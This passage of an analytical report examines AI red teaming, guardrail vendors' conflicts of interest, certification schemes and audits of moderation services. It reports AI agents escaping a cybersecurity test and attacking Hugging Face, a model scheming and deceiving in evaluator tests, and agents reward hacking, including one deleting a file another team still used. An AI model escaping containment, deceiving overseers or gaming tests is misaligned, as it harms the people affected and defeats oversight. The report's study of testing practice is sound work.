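A vendor that sent GPT-6.1 Terra 100 messages would have about a three-in-four chance of finding nothing. It could honestly report that, but a fraudster using software to send 1,000 messages would probably succeed.

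If *n* attempts all fail, a buyer can still estimate how high the true success rate might be. The highest plausible rate *p*, at the usual 95% level, solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A buyer can't work this out if the report omits the number of attempts.

Counting attempts isn't enough to judge a red-teaming exercise, because some testers are much better than others. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants broke anything, so a company that hired one of the others would have received a report with no successful attacks. The average contestant sent about 1,260 messages, enough for nearly everyone to succeed if all attempts had been equally good. Some people no doubt gave up early, but a skilled minority probably also accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

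The length of a test also affects its result, and a model that passes a four-hour engagement might fail a two-day one. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some freely available Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

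Models have become harder to break since then. Fredrikson said attacks on AI agents take much more technical expertise than attacks on chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to make them. A rise in clean reports could therefore come from better models, a shortage of good testers, or both.

### What studies of red teaming have found

Researchers questioned red teaming soon after AI companies began to advertise it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent exercises and a large body of research, and found that it was still unclear what the term meant and how the practice related to red teaming in cybersecurity. They thought companies might use it effectively privately, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting anyone. They proposed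 a list of questions for anyone planning such an exercise.

AI companies have since gained much more experience, but the distinction remains useful. A developer can learn how to fix its model from one successful attack even if the red team missed a hundred others, but a customer who reads that the model "passed red teaming" needs to know about the attacks the team missed.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teaming concentrates too narrowly on technical faults in models. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to question whether a plan suited the problem. A red team in that tradition might ask a shop why its chatbot needs to read unchecked reviews, or what happens when a defrauded customer calls to complain. A vendor whose contract covers only the model has little reason to ask either question.

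Microsoft's red team described its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team tries to imitate real attacks on complete products, which can expose faults that tests of the model alone would miss. The paper sets out the threat model that guides the team's operations and draws eight lessons, illustrated with cases. It is a valuable account of what red teams can find because it covers so many products, but the team selected the cases from its own work, so they can't show how much red teams miss.

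One direct way to measure how much two red teams' findings differ would be to give both teams the same system, scope and number of days, and compare what they find. Such comparisons are hard to find, partly because clients keep the reports private. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic said that designing such tests involves a huge number of choices and that no single team can explore all the useful ideas, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. This is a good reason to expect two teams' findings to differ, but a buyer can't tell from it how large the difference would be.

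The overlap would also help to estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's 20, so its 15 may be about a quarter of all the weaknesses. That would make about 60 in total. The teams found 30 between them, so they would have missed about 30. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

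The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the shop should probably expect more than 60. A second team roughly doubles the bill, but it can show a client how much to trust the first report.

### Outside testers in developers' own reports

The largest AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and tests. Some cards name outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. METR also contributed a report on the next model's capabilities, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos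 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published in November.

METR's agreement has some value because METR could have disagreed, but it concerned only one of several risks. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than to anything an outside tester had found. The company reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity in Fable 5.1, though how reassuring that is depends on who looked for one and for how long.

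#### Access and time

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) says that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release. This is much like testing a shop's chatbot through its chat window. Such tests can show how a model responds to an attack, but not whether staff monitor the agents that the developer uses internally. The paper recommends continuous assessments by outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and detailed public reports at least every three months.

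Anthropic started giving a METR team such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that SecureBio and the outsourcing firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

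Good access is of limited use without enough time to review the material. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The outside investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly as early as May.

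This was an investigation of an incident rather than a red-team test, but it raises the same difficulty. Outsiders who examine one week closely can describe that week reliably and still know little about the two months before it. The title of a 2026 Brookings piece, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, states the general point.

#### Publication and independence

Developers may also want some control over when findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but it becomes a problem if the developer can extend it indefinitely. A fixed deadline would avoid that, provided the tester may publish after it whether or not the developer has fixed the problem.

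A tester that is free to publish may still want an invitation to test the next model. In a sharply critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that a new independence standard for evaluators can't deal with this pressure. He adds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His opening example, about a tester whose sister works at the company he is evaluating, is satirical, so it doesn't show that anyone has softened a report. But the incentive he describes is real, and it's stronger for a commercial vendor that depends on repeat business than for a non-profit with other funding.

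Non-profits have financial ties as well. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the AI evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations. Readers of its reports can at least take these ties into account, which few clients of commercial vendors can do.

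#### Findings and releases

In one well-known case in 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card and released a later version, which it said no longer had the underlying fault. It is hard to know how much Apollo's advice mattered, because Anthropic was still correcting the model when Apollo tested it.

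System cards would understate the influence of outside testers in any case, because developers publish them for models they release. If a red team's findings led a developer to abandon a model, there would normally be no card to record them.

### Testers with other products to sell

A red team that depends on its client for business may be tempted to find too few problems. Some vendors also sell other products or services, which gives them a reason to find more problems, or problems of a particular kind.

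#### Alice

Alice sells both red teaming (WonderBuild) and a guardrail (WonderFence). If WonderBuild finds 30 ways to attack the shop's chatbot, the shop becomes a likely customer for WonderFence. This gives Alice a reason to test thoroughly, which is good for the shop, but less reason to emphasize attacks that WonderFence can't stop or cheaper remedies.

Buying red teaming and a guardrail from the same company has practical advantages. The people who found the attacks know what the guardrail needs to block, and the shop deals with only one supplier. The shop could keep most of that benefit and reduce the conflict of interest by having another company do the retest.

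#### Mindgard

In May 2026, Mindgard launched GuardBuster, a service that tests other companies' guardrails. In its press release on Business Wire, Mindgard criticized narrow or vendor-influenced tests for leaving buyers unable to judge guardrails. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* states that the market has hundreds of guardrails, most of them still immature.

The independent tests from Edinburgh and Paris support much of this. Still, Mindgard earns money when buyers doubt their guardrails, and it competes with some companies that sell guardrails. Its website compares Mindgard with Prompt Security, which offers both guardrails and risk scores.

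Mindgard's product chief, Aaron Portnoy, told SecurityBrief US that the company is "the complement to any guardrail" and helps customers push back on vendors that provide poor assessments. He also called for tests that show which attacks a guardrail stops and where it begins to fail, which would be much more useful than a pass-or-fail result. A buyer should check that such a test also counts false alarms.

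#### Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes a tool for testing AI applications, including those that run on models from OpenAI's rivals. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*.

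A company that uses Promptfoo to choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then be relying on a tool owned by one of the three. Sacra's investor research piece *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the main risk is losing buyers' trust, even though the software still works with all the main developers' models. Sacra expects some buyers to prefer more neutral suppliers, such as Protect AI. But Protect AI belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own security products, so it is neutral only between model developers.

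OpenAI justifies the purchase by saying that companies need systematic ways to test agents before deploying them, and clear records for later oversight. Building the tests into the platform would make them easier for customers to run. Promptfoo's command-line tool and code library are open source, so outsiders can check whether they test OpenAI's models less strictly than others. This is a safeguard as long as OpenAI keeps the code open and someone checks it.

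#### Gray Swan

Gray Swan launched a tracker on 1 December 2026 that ranks models from companies that are also its clients. Kahn reports that Gray Swan helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI also sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest that Gray Swan launched in October.

One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. In one scenario, the agent has to free up shared storage, and one agent deleted a file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

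Gray Swan has a closer connection with OpenAI, whose model it ranks first for honest behaviour. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and its chief scientist, leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported in September that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

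The results don't suggest simple favouritism towards clients. Google is also a client, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last for reward hacking, cheating in 62.8% of runs. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 further tests, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed.

Developers that pay Gray Swan to test their models privately may gain an advantage in the public ranking, because they learn which faults its researchers look for and can fix them before the public test. Their models would then be safer in those respects, but the ranking might exaggerate how much safer they are in others.

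Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations, as Faisal notes. It also says it keeps editorial control over the results, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story (2026). Gray Swan promises to publish every result on the tracker, and this matters most because it prevents the selective publication that makes a single commissioned test hard to interpret. Like the laboratories that test guardrails, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders have the same difficulty judging them.

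Small differences in the ranking may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between its rate and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain.

Gray Swan sells protection as well as tests. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and promotes a safety technique for companies that build freely downloadable models, which did badly in several of the tracker's tests. On 2 December, the company added a prompt injection result for Nemotron to the tracker under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protection. If so, the tracker now compares Gray Swan's product with the models it is supposed to protect, and that comparison needs more outside checking than a ranking of other companies' work.

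### Researchers whom nobody pays

Unpaid researchers have no client to please or guardrail to sell, and they choose their own targets, so they may test for harms that no deployer would pay to investigate. Their main difficulty is getting permission, because a developer can't easily tell someone who tries jailbreaks on a chatbot to report them from someone who means to use them, and can close either person's account.

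Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The brief proposed a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish good-faith research. This would bring in more testers, and more varied ones, than developers choose to hire. Some developers may have changed their terms since February 2025.

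Even with a safe harbour, unpaid researchers would normally start after a model's release and would see only the finished product. Paid testers can examine an unreleased model with its guardrails off, but they may have to sign away the right to discuss what they find. A developer has reason to want both, because each can find problems that the other can't.

Public contests offer a compromise in which the organiser chooses the targets and publishes the scores, while contestants get a chance of prize money and permission to attack. The same attacks on a developer's ordinary product might get their accounts closed. Contests also attract people whom a company would be unlikely to hire. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules.

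## Surveys, standards and certificates: how buyers judge safety

Few companies can test their own chatbot against thousands of attacks before launch, or test several guardrails on new attacks and harmless messages. The rest still have to decide whether their chatbot is safe enough for customers. Many look instead at what other companies do, the risks on a well-known list, and whether a supplier has a certificate.

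### What buyers say they need

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, surveyed its members about safety in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues received 110 responses, about half of them from enterprises. On average, respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. Their main reasons, in order, were legal concerns, regulation and customer satisfaction.

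The respondents did not trust current benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red teaming and better guardrails. Two thirds had not seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, perhaps because some uses, such as summarising meeting notes, carry little risk. The answers suggest that many companies deploy AI without tests they trust.

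Respondents learned about safety mainly from their own teams and from the standards agency NIST. Only some used specialised vendors or cloud providers. This is modest evidence against the idea that vendors teach buyers what safety means, but the respondents belonged to an AI alliance and probably know more about safety than an online shop does.

The alliance had a little over 140 members, and about 27 of them (19%) were enterprises, but around 55 survey responses came from enterprises. Some enterprises therefore probably answered more than once, and a few large members may account for much of the result.

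Meta and IBM, which led the group behind the survey, both publish guardrails, and two of the 11 contributors worked for HydroX AI, a safety vendor. Such companies provide evaluations, red teaming and guardrails, so they could benefit from calls for better ones. The distrust of benchmarks is more convincing, because HydroX publishes safety rankings of models and gains nothing when people doubt such rankings.

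### The OWASP list and the products sold against it

The best-known list of risks for chatbots is OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. Nearly 500 people, more than 125 of them active contributors, produced the first edition in 2023. They wrote up 43 possible threats and chose ten through several rounds of voting. The list therefore reflects which threats the group, mostly security specialists, considered most serious, rather than how often each kind of attack happens.

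The catalogue page *OWASP GenAI Security* lists six of the current headings: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data, supply chain, data poisoning, output handling and excessive agency. The other four cover leaked system instructions, weaknesses in the databases that chatbots search, misinformation, and use so heavy that it runs up costs or stops the service. A shop's chatbot would have excessive agency if it could issue refunds without approval.

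No heading in OWASP's list covers a model that encourages self-harm, harasses someone, discriminates against a customer or helps a user plan a fraud. Some of these harms can result from a jailbreak, which OWASP treats as a form of prompt injection. But a chatbot can give a distressed teenager dangerous advice without anyone attacking it. Leaving these harms out is reasonable for a security list, but a buyer who treats it as a complete list of risks will miss them.

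OWASP also runs a product directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, which had 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones. Visitors can sort it by Top 10 heading. OWASP says the directory is not an endorsement, and many entries read as though the sellers wrote them. Alice's entry mentions "the world's largest adversarial intelligence dataset", Fiddler AI's advertises the industry's fastest guardrails, and Aqua Security's includes a promise to address the vulnerabilities in the Top 10. A buyer worried about prompt injection can go from that heading to a choice of products in a minute or two, but the descriptions focus on features and speed rather than detection and false-positive rates.

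Terms from OWASP's list also appear in test results. When F5 published its scores from the SecureIQLab test described earlier, one category was "excessive agency". That month, OWASP (2026) welcomed F5 as one of eight new sponsors of the project behind the list. A buyer who sees the phrase in OWASP's list, the laboratory's results and F5's advertising could mistake these for three independent opinions about what matters.

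#### What sponsors get

A company with more than 1,000 employees pays $35,000 a year for gold sponsorship or $15,000 for silver, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*. The lowest rate, for a start-up, is $7,500. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* lists the benefits as logos in each document the project produces, joint webinars and badges for sponsors' websites. It also says sponsorship doesn't affect the project's governance.

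The dates partly support OWASP. OWASP (2024) announced the sponsorship programme with the 2025 edition of the Top 10, more than a year after the first edition, so sponsors' fees can't have produced the original headings. The fees are also tiny compared with the $180 million that F5 paid for CalypsoAI.

Sponsors contribute work as well as money. Fujitsu told OWASP that it contributes to the guidelines and uses the project's work in developing its own security scanners. NeuralTrust, which sells a firewall for language models, called itself a sponsor of and contributor to the newer Top 10 for AI agents. The chief architect of Straiker, which sells guardrails and red teaming, is an active contributor to the project. These people have useful experience, and OWASP publishes its work openly for review, but they also know which headings their employers' products can address.

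OWASP listed five former sponsors that larger security companies had bought, including Lakera, CalypsoAI and Pangea, and said the purchases underlined its frameworks' "foundational role" in shaping the AI security market. The purchases don't prove that, because the buyers might have wanted the same start-ups even if OWASP had never published its frameworks.

### AIUC-1, a certificate linked to insurance

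Buyers who have only a list of risks must find out for themselves whether a supplier has dealt with them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers to have someone else check. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's plan to combine a standard for AI agents, audits and liability cover. Co-founder Rune Kvist compared the approach with car safety: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing".

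The comparison is too favorable to AIUC. Many car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the best-known American crash-test body, and it publishes ratings whether or not a manufacturer asks for one. Companies that want an AIUC-1 certificate, by contrast, must apply and pay for it.

AIUC describes its certification process in *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The standard calls for tests of the agent at least every three months, covering attacks, harmful or off-topic answers, invented facts and misuse of connected tools.

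#### What AIUC-1 says about guardrails

Under requirement B005 in the July 2026 version, a company should use automated moderation to filter what users type before it reaches the model, for example by connecting a third-party moderation service and setting thresholds. The company "may" also evaluate the filter's false positives and false negatives, but does not have to.

Taken alone, B005 comes close to counting a purchase as evidence of safety. The online shop could meet its main requirement by connecting one of the filters that missed most harmful requests in the independent tests and setting a threshold. Other parts of the standard make this more likely to be noticed, since the testers should find out if the quarterly attacks get past a weak filter.

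Nothing similar protects the shop from a filter that blocks too much. All six outside tests in AIUC-1 check for things an agent shouldn't do, and none requires the tester to send harmless questions and count the refusals.

A guardrail can also change a lot in the three months between tests. Lakera was updating its guardrail every day when the Edinburgh researchers tested it, so a similar product could change about 90 times before the next test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a change of model or guardrail should trigger a new assessment of whatever it affects. That would help if the deployer knows that its vendor has changed something.

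The standard relies more on documents for the most serious kinds of misuse. Under requirement F002, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, companies must "implement or document" guardrails, and the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. This makes sense for a company that uses another developer's model and has no staff who could test it for these dangers. But the certificate is then based on the developer's assurance, with no independent check.

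#### Who has a reason to be strict

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises three problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking the certificate decides which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent". The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Finally, AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with issuer-paid credit ratings.

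AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money when certified agents caused losses. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer. Under that arrangement, AIUC would suffer if bad results drove the insurer away, but it wouldn't pay for each failure, and in the meantime it would earn more by certifying more agents. Mindgard also has an interest, since it markets a service that prepares companies for the certificate.

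AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* takes the founders' argument further by proposing compulsory liability insurance for the largest AI developers, so that insurers would assess risks with their own capital at stake. An insurer that had to pay for an agent's mistakes would care much less about who wrote the standard than about whether certified agents caused fewer losses.

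AIUC discloses its commercial interest and is fairly candid about the limits of certificates. It says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer's deployment is set up properly, and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can produce false confidence in many places at once. Sellers are less careful about these limits. In AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, said its certificate meant it was leading the industry in having its guardrails tested. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from BSI, a British standards company that sells the certification, calls the result "credible, independent evidence".

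Insurance could eventually give such a certificate more power than any list has. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which could not unload at most major ports without insurance, so exports collapsed. If insurers became reluctant to cover AI agents without a certificate, whoever wrote the certificate's requirements would largely decide which agents companies could afford to deploy.

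### ISO 42001 and analysts' rankings

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The organisation pays an accredited certification body to check whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its own work. As Zeltser points out, the standard covers the management system, not the behaviour of an agent. A company with an excellent procedure for choosing guardrails could still choose poor ones.

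The procedure still has some value, because an ISO 42001 auditor would ask who at the company is responsible for reading a guardrail's logs. If nobody is, even a guardrail with a good test score won't help for long. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates because they cover different things.

Analyst firms rank or classify vendors for buyers who want a shortlist. In November 2026 the Chinese security company NSFOCUS publicised its place in a report from the research firm IDC. The report covered 24 technologies and listed NSFOCUS under 12 of them, more than any other security vendor, according to Sina Tech (2026). That count shows how broad the company's range is, but not how well its products work. The report was also about security software that uses AI, which is different from software that protects a chatbot.

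Analysts can also help a seller create a product category. Huawei (2019) announced a white paper, released jointly with Forrester, that "defined" a new generation of AI firewalls. Forrester normally writes such papers for a fee. Seven years later, China had an industry standard for AI firewalls, and Huawei had led the drafting.

### China's standard for AI firewalls

The China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance (CCIA) proposed the standard, T/CCIA 006-2026, and Huawei wrote it with more than 20 companies, universities and institutes. China.com's promotional article on the launch, *Huawei Works with Industry on an AI Firewall Security Specification* (2026), says the standard builds on the 2020 national standard for ordinary firewalls. The drafters added requirements to deal with attacks that use AI and with risks specific to AI systems.

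About two months later, a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, released its first test results. Huawei's USG6855G firewall passed. Eastday's *First AI Firewall Tests by the Saixi Laboratory* (2026) doesn't include scores, detection rates, false-positive rates or the number of products that failed.

A company that leads the drafting of a standard knows the requirements long before its competitors do. Huawei's part in writing this standard doesn't prove that the test was easy, and Huawei didn't run the test.

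A chatbot's owner also learns less from a pass than the name "AI firewall" suggests. It can mean a network firewall that uses AI to spot intruders, or a filter that protects an AI system, such as the one in Akamai's *Firewall for AI*. Huawei says its AI firewalls can recognise prompt injection, according to China.com's *Huawei Releases AIFW Technical White Paper* (2026). The announcement of the test result instead highlights the product's ability to spot unknown malicious traffic, AI-generated attacks and hidden intrusions. The shop couldn't tell from that announcement whether the firewall would stop the kettle review.

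A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security runs a separate test of guardrails for language models, which is closer to what the shop needs. The security company Venustech announced in November that its gateway was in the first group to pass at the "enhanced" level. The gateway checks for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and sensitive information, but the company's text, China.com's *Venustech AI Security Gateway Certified as a Guardrail Product* (2026), again contains no figures. A buyer choosing between two products that had passed could not tell which missed fewer attacks.

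| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Who pays | Is performance tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and its controls | AIUC and auditors it accredits | The company seeking the certificate | Yes, every three months, but not for false alarms |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An accredited certification body | The organisation | No |
| IDC's 2026 report | Vendors' place in 24 technologies | IDC's analysts | NSFOCUS's publicity doesn't say | NSFOCUS's publicity gives no test results |
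| T/CCIA 006-2026 | AI firewalls | A state standards laboratory | The announcement doesn't say | Yes, but with only a pass made public |
| Ministry of Public Security test | Guardrails for language models | A ministry research institute | The announcement doesn't say | Yes, but with only a pass made public |

### What law and official guidance require

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, so it doesn't cover the shop. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. Developers who sign must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and proof that they bought a guardrail wouldn't show that they had done so.

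The code does create work for outside testers. Signatories generally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Red-team vendors therefore have a better claim to official backing under the code than guardrail vendors do.

The EU's AI Act provides another way for an industry text to gain legal weight. A high-risk AI system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. European standards bodies write those standards with help from companies. OWASP's AI Exchange, a sister project of the Top 10, lists the European bodies CEN and CENELEC among its collaborators and invites sponsors to contribute "key insights" on threats and controls. A sponsor's idea could therefore end up in a standard with legal effect, although other experts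 and national bodies would have many chances to change it first.

Texas comes closer to rewarding companies for buying a service. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming. A company could use a vendor's report to support this defence, but only if the testing found the violation.

Chinese guidance has been unusually specific about results. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on generative AI services, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These limits are a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate for the whole service, so a deployer can't meet them just by owning a filter. The Chinese government defines the categories of forbidden content, which include political ones.

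A newer official Chinese guide covers AI agents from assessment to retirement, according to Song's (2026) report on the technology site ZOL about an NSFOCUS event. NSFOCUS helped to draft the guide and told the audience that it would become an important reference for purchasing, security inspections and deciding who is liable. The company was launching products at the same event, so it had a commercial reason to stress the guide's importance. If inspectors do use the guide this way, deployers will find it easiest to buy whatever matches its headings.

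None of these rules makes buying a guardrail sufficient proof that a deployment is safe. A purchase can still help in practice, because an inspector or a customer's lawyer who is short on time can check that a company has a guardrail much more easily than they can check that it works.

### How far vendors define safe deployment

Vendors have the most direct influence when they write the requirements. Huawei led the Chinese firewall standard, NSFOCUS helped with the guide on agents, and Amazon, F5 and Microsoft worked on the NSS Labs papers for buyers. In its *Proposal for new work item X.fr-SGAI* (May 2026), China Telecom asked the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to start work on requirements for security gateways for AI services. Setting requirements for gateways assumes that they help make AI services secure.

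Authorship is often shared, though. A January 2026 draft of official Chinese guidance on AI applications (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) names 22 drafting organisations: six technology companies, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, two banks, and 14 research institutes and government centres. The banks will have to use AI under this guidance, and they gain little from requirements that exist only to sell products.

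Sponsorship is weaker evidence of influence. OWASP's sponsors bought publicity, and the original list was published before sponsorship was available. The list's advice on excessive agency also counts against the idea that vendors control it. OWASP recommends giving the model fewer functions, fewer permissions and less freedom to act without approval, all of which a company can do without buying anything.

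Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence that vendors influence OWASP's list. Akamai's sales sheet mentions prompt injection, data leaks and data poisoning, much as the list does, but any company selling protection for chatbots would have to describe these attacks. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions that Trend Micro is a gold sponsor. This shows that the list is useful in marketing, but not that Trend Micro changed its contents.

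Vendors therefore seem to have more influence over which products count as a sensible response than over which risks people worry about. They have strong positions in product standards, such as those for firewalls and gateways, which few people outside the trade would volunteer to help write. The rules with the most legal force describe results and leave companies to choose how to achieve them.

Defenders of shared lists can also argue that they help buyers like the shop, which would otherwise have no guidance. Tim Schulz, chief executive of the security company Starseer, told OWASP that his company recommends OWASP's frameworks to people who ask where to start. A shop employee who read the entry on prompt injection would learn that an attack can come from a document as well as from a customer, and might ask a vendor whether its guardrail checks reviews. OWASP also publishes criteria for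 judging red-team vendors, which give inexperienced buyers some awkward questions to ask.

This is a good argument for having the lists, even with vendors' help. The argument is weaker for harms that the lists omit, and a company that addresses only the ten headings may feel safer than it is. The shop also can't use the lists to judge which of two guardrails is better.

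## Vendor products in use: audits, incidents and enforcement

Evidence of how a product behaves once customers depend on it comes from researchers who query live services, from incidents that become public, and occasionally from regulators. Certificates and test scores provide little such evidence. Most of what is available concerns content moderation and identity checks, which companies have been buying for longer than guardrails.

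### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five services that score text for hate speech. The services came from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google (its Natural Language API) and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw (the free Perspective API). They worked from March to August 2024 and had no access to the models' inner workings.

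They queried the same services that customers used, but with texts from four research collections that had similar numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The audit is therefore closer to an independent test than to a record of any platform's decisions. The table gives results for two of the collections, one made up of long reader comments in which the abuse is mostly open and one focused on stereotypes and insinuation.

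| Service | Open hate missed | Harmless comments flagged | Implied hate missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Google Natural Language API | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

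Google's service missed the least hate, but it also flagged about half of the harmless text. Amazon's balanced these two errors best on both collections. It did much worse on a third collection of mostly subtle, computer-generated hate, where it missed 52% and Perspective missed 75%.

Jigsaw had reported scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on a measure of how reliably a service rates hateful text above harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The audit found 0.97 on the reader comments, which Jigsaw itself had released, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections. Jigsaw's figures were accurate for text like its own, but a platform with different users could not rely on them.

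#### Errors about particular groups

Many false alarms came from words that name a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 computer-written texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 flags were wrong. In another experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the word for a minority group in a sentence with one for the corresponding majority. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latin American people usually lowered the score slightly, which may help explain why some services missed more hate directed at them.

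The researchers also read about 2,000 of the services' errors on two of the collections. They disagreed with the collection's label in 7% to 12% of the misses, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The services' real miss rates on those collections are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published rates, but not by enough to change the overall findings.

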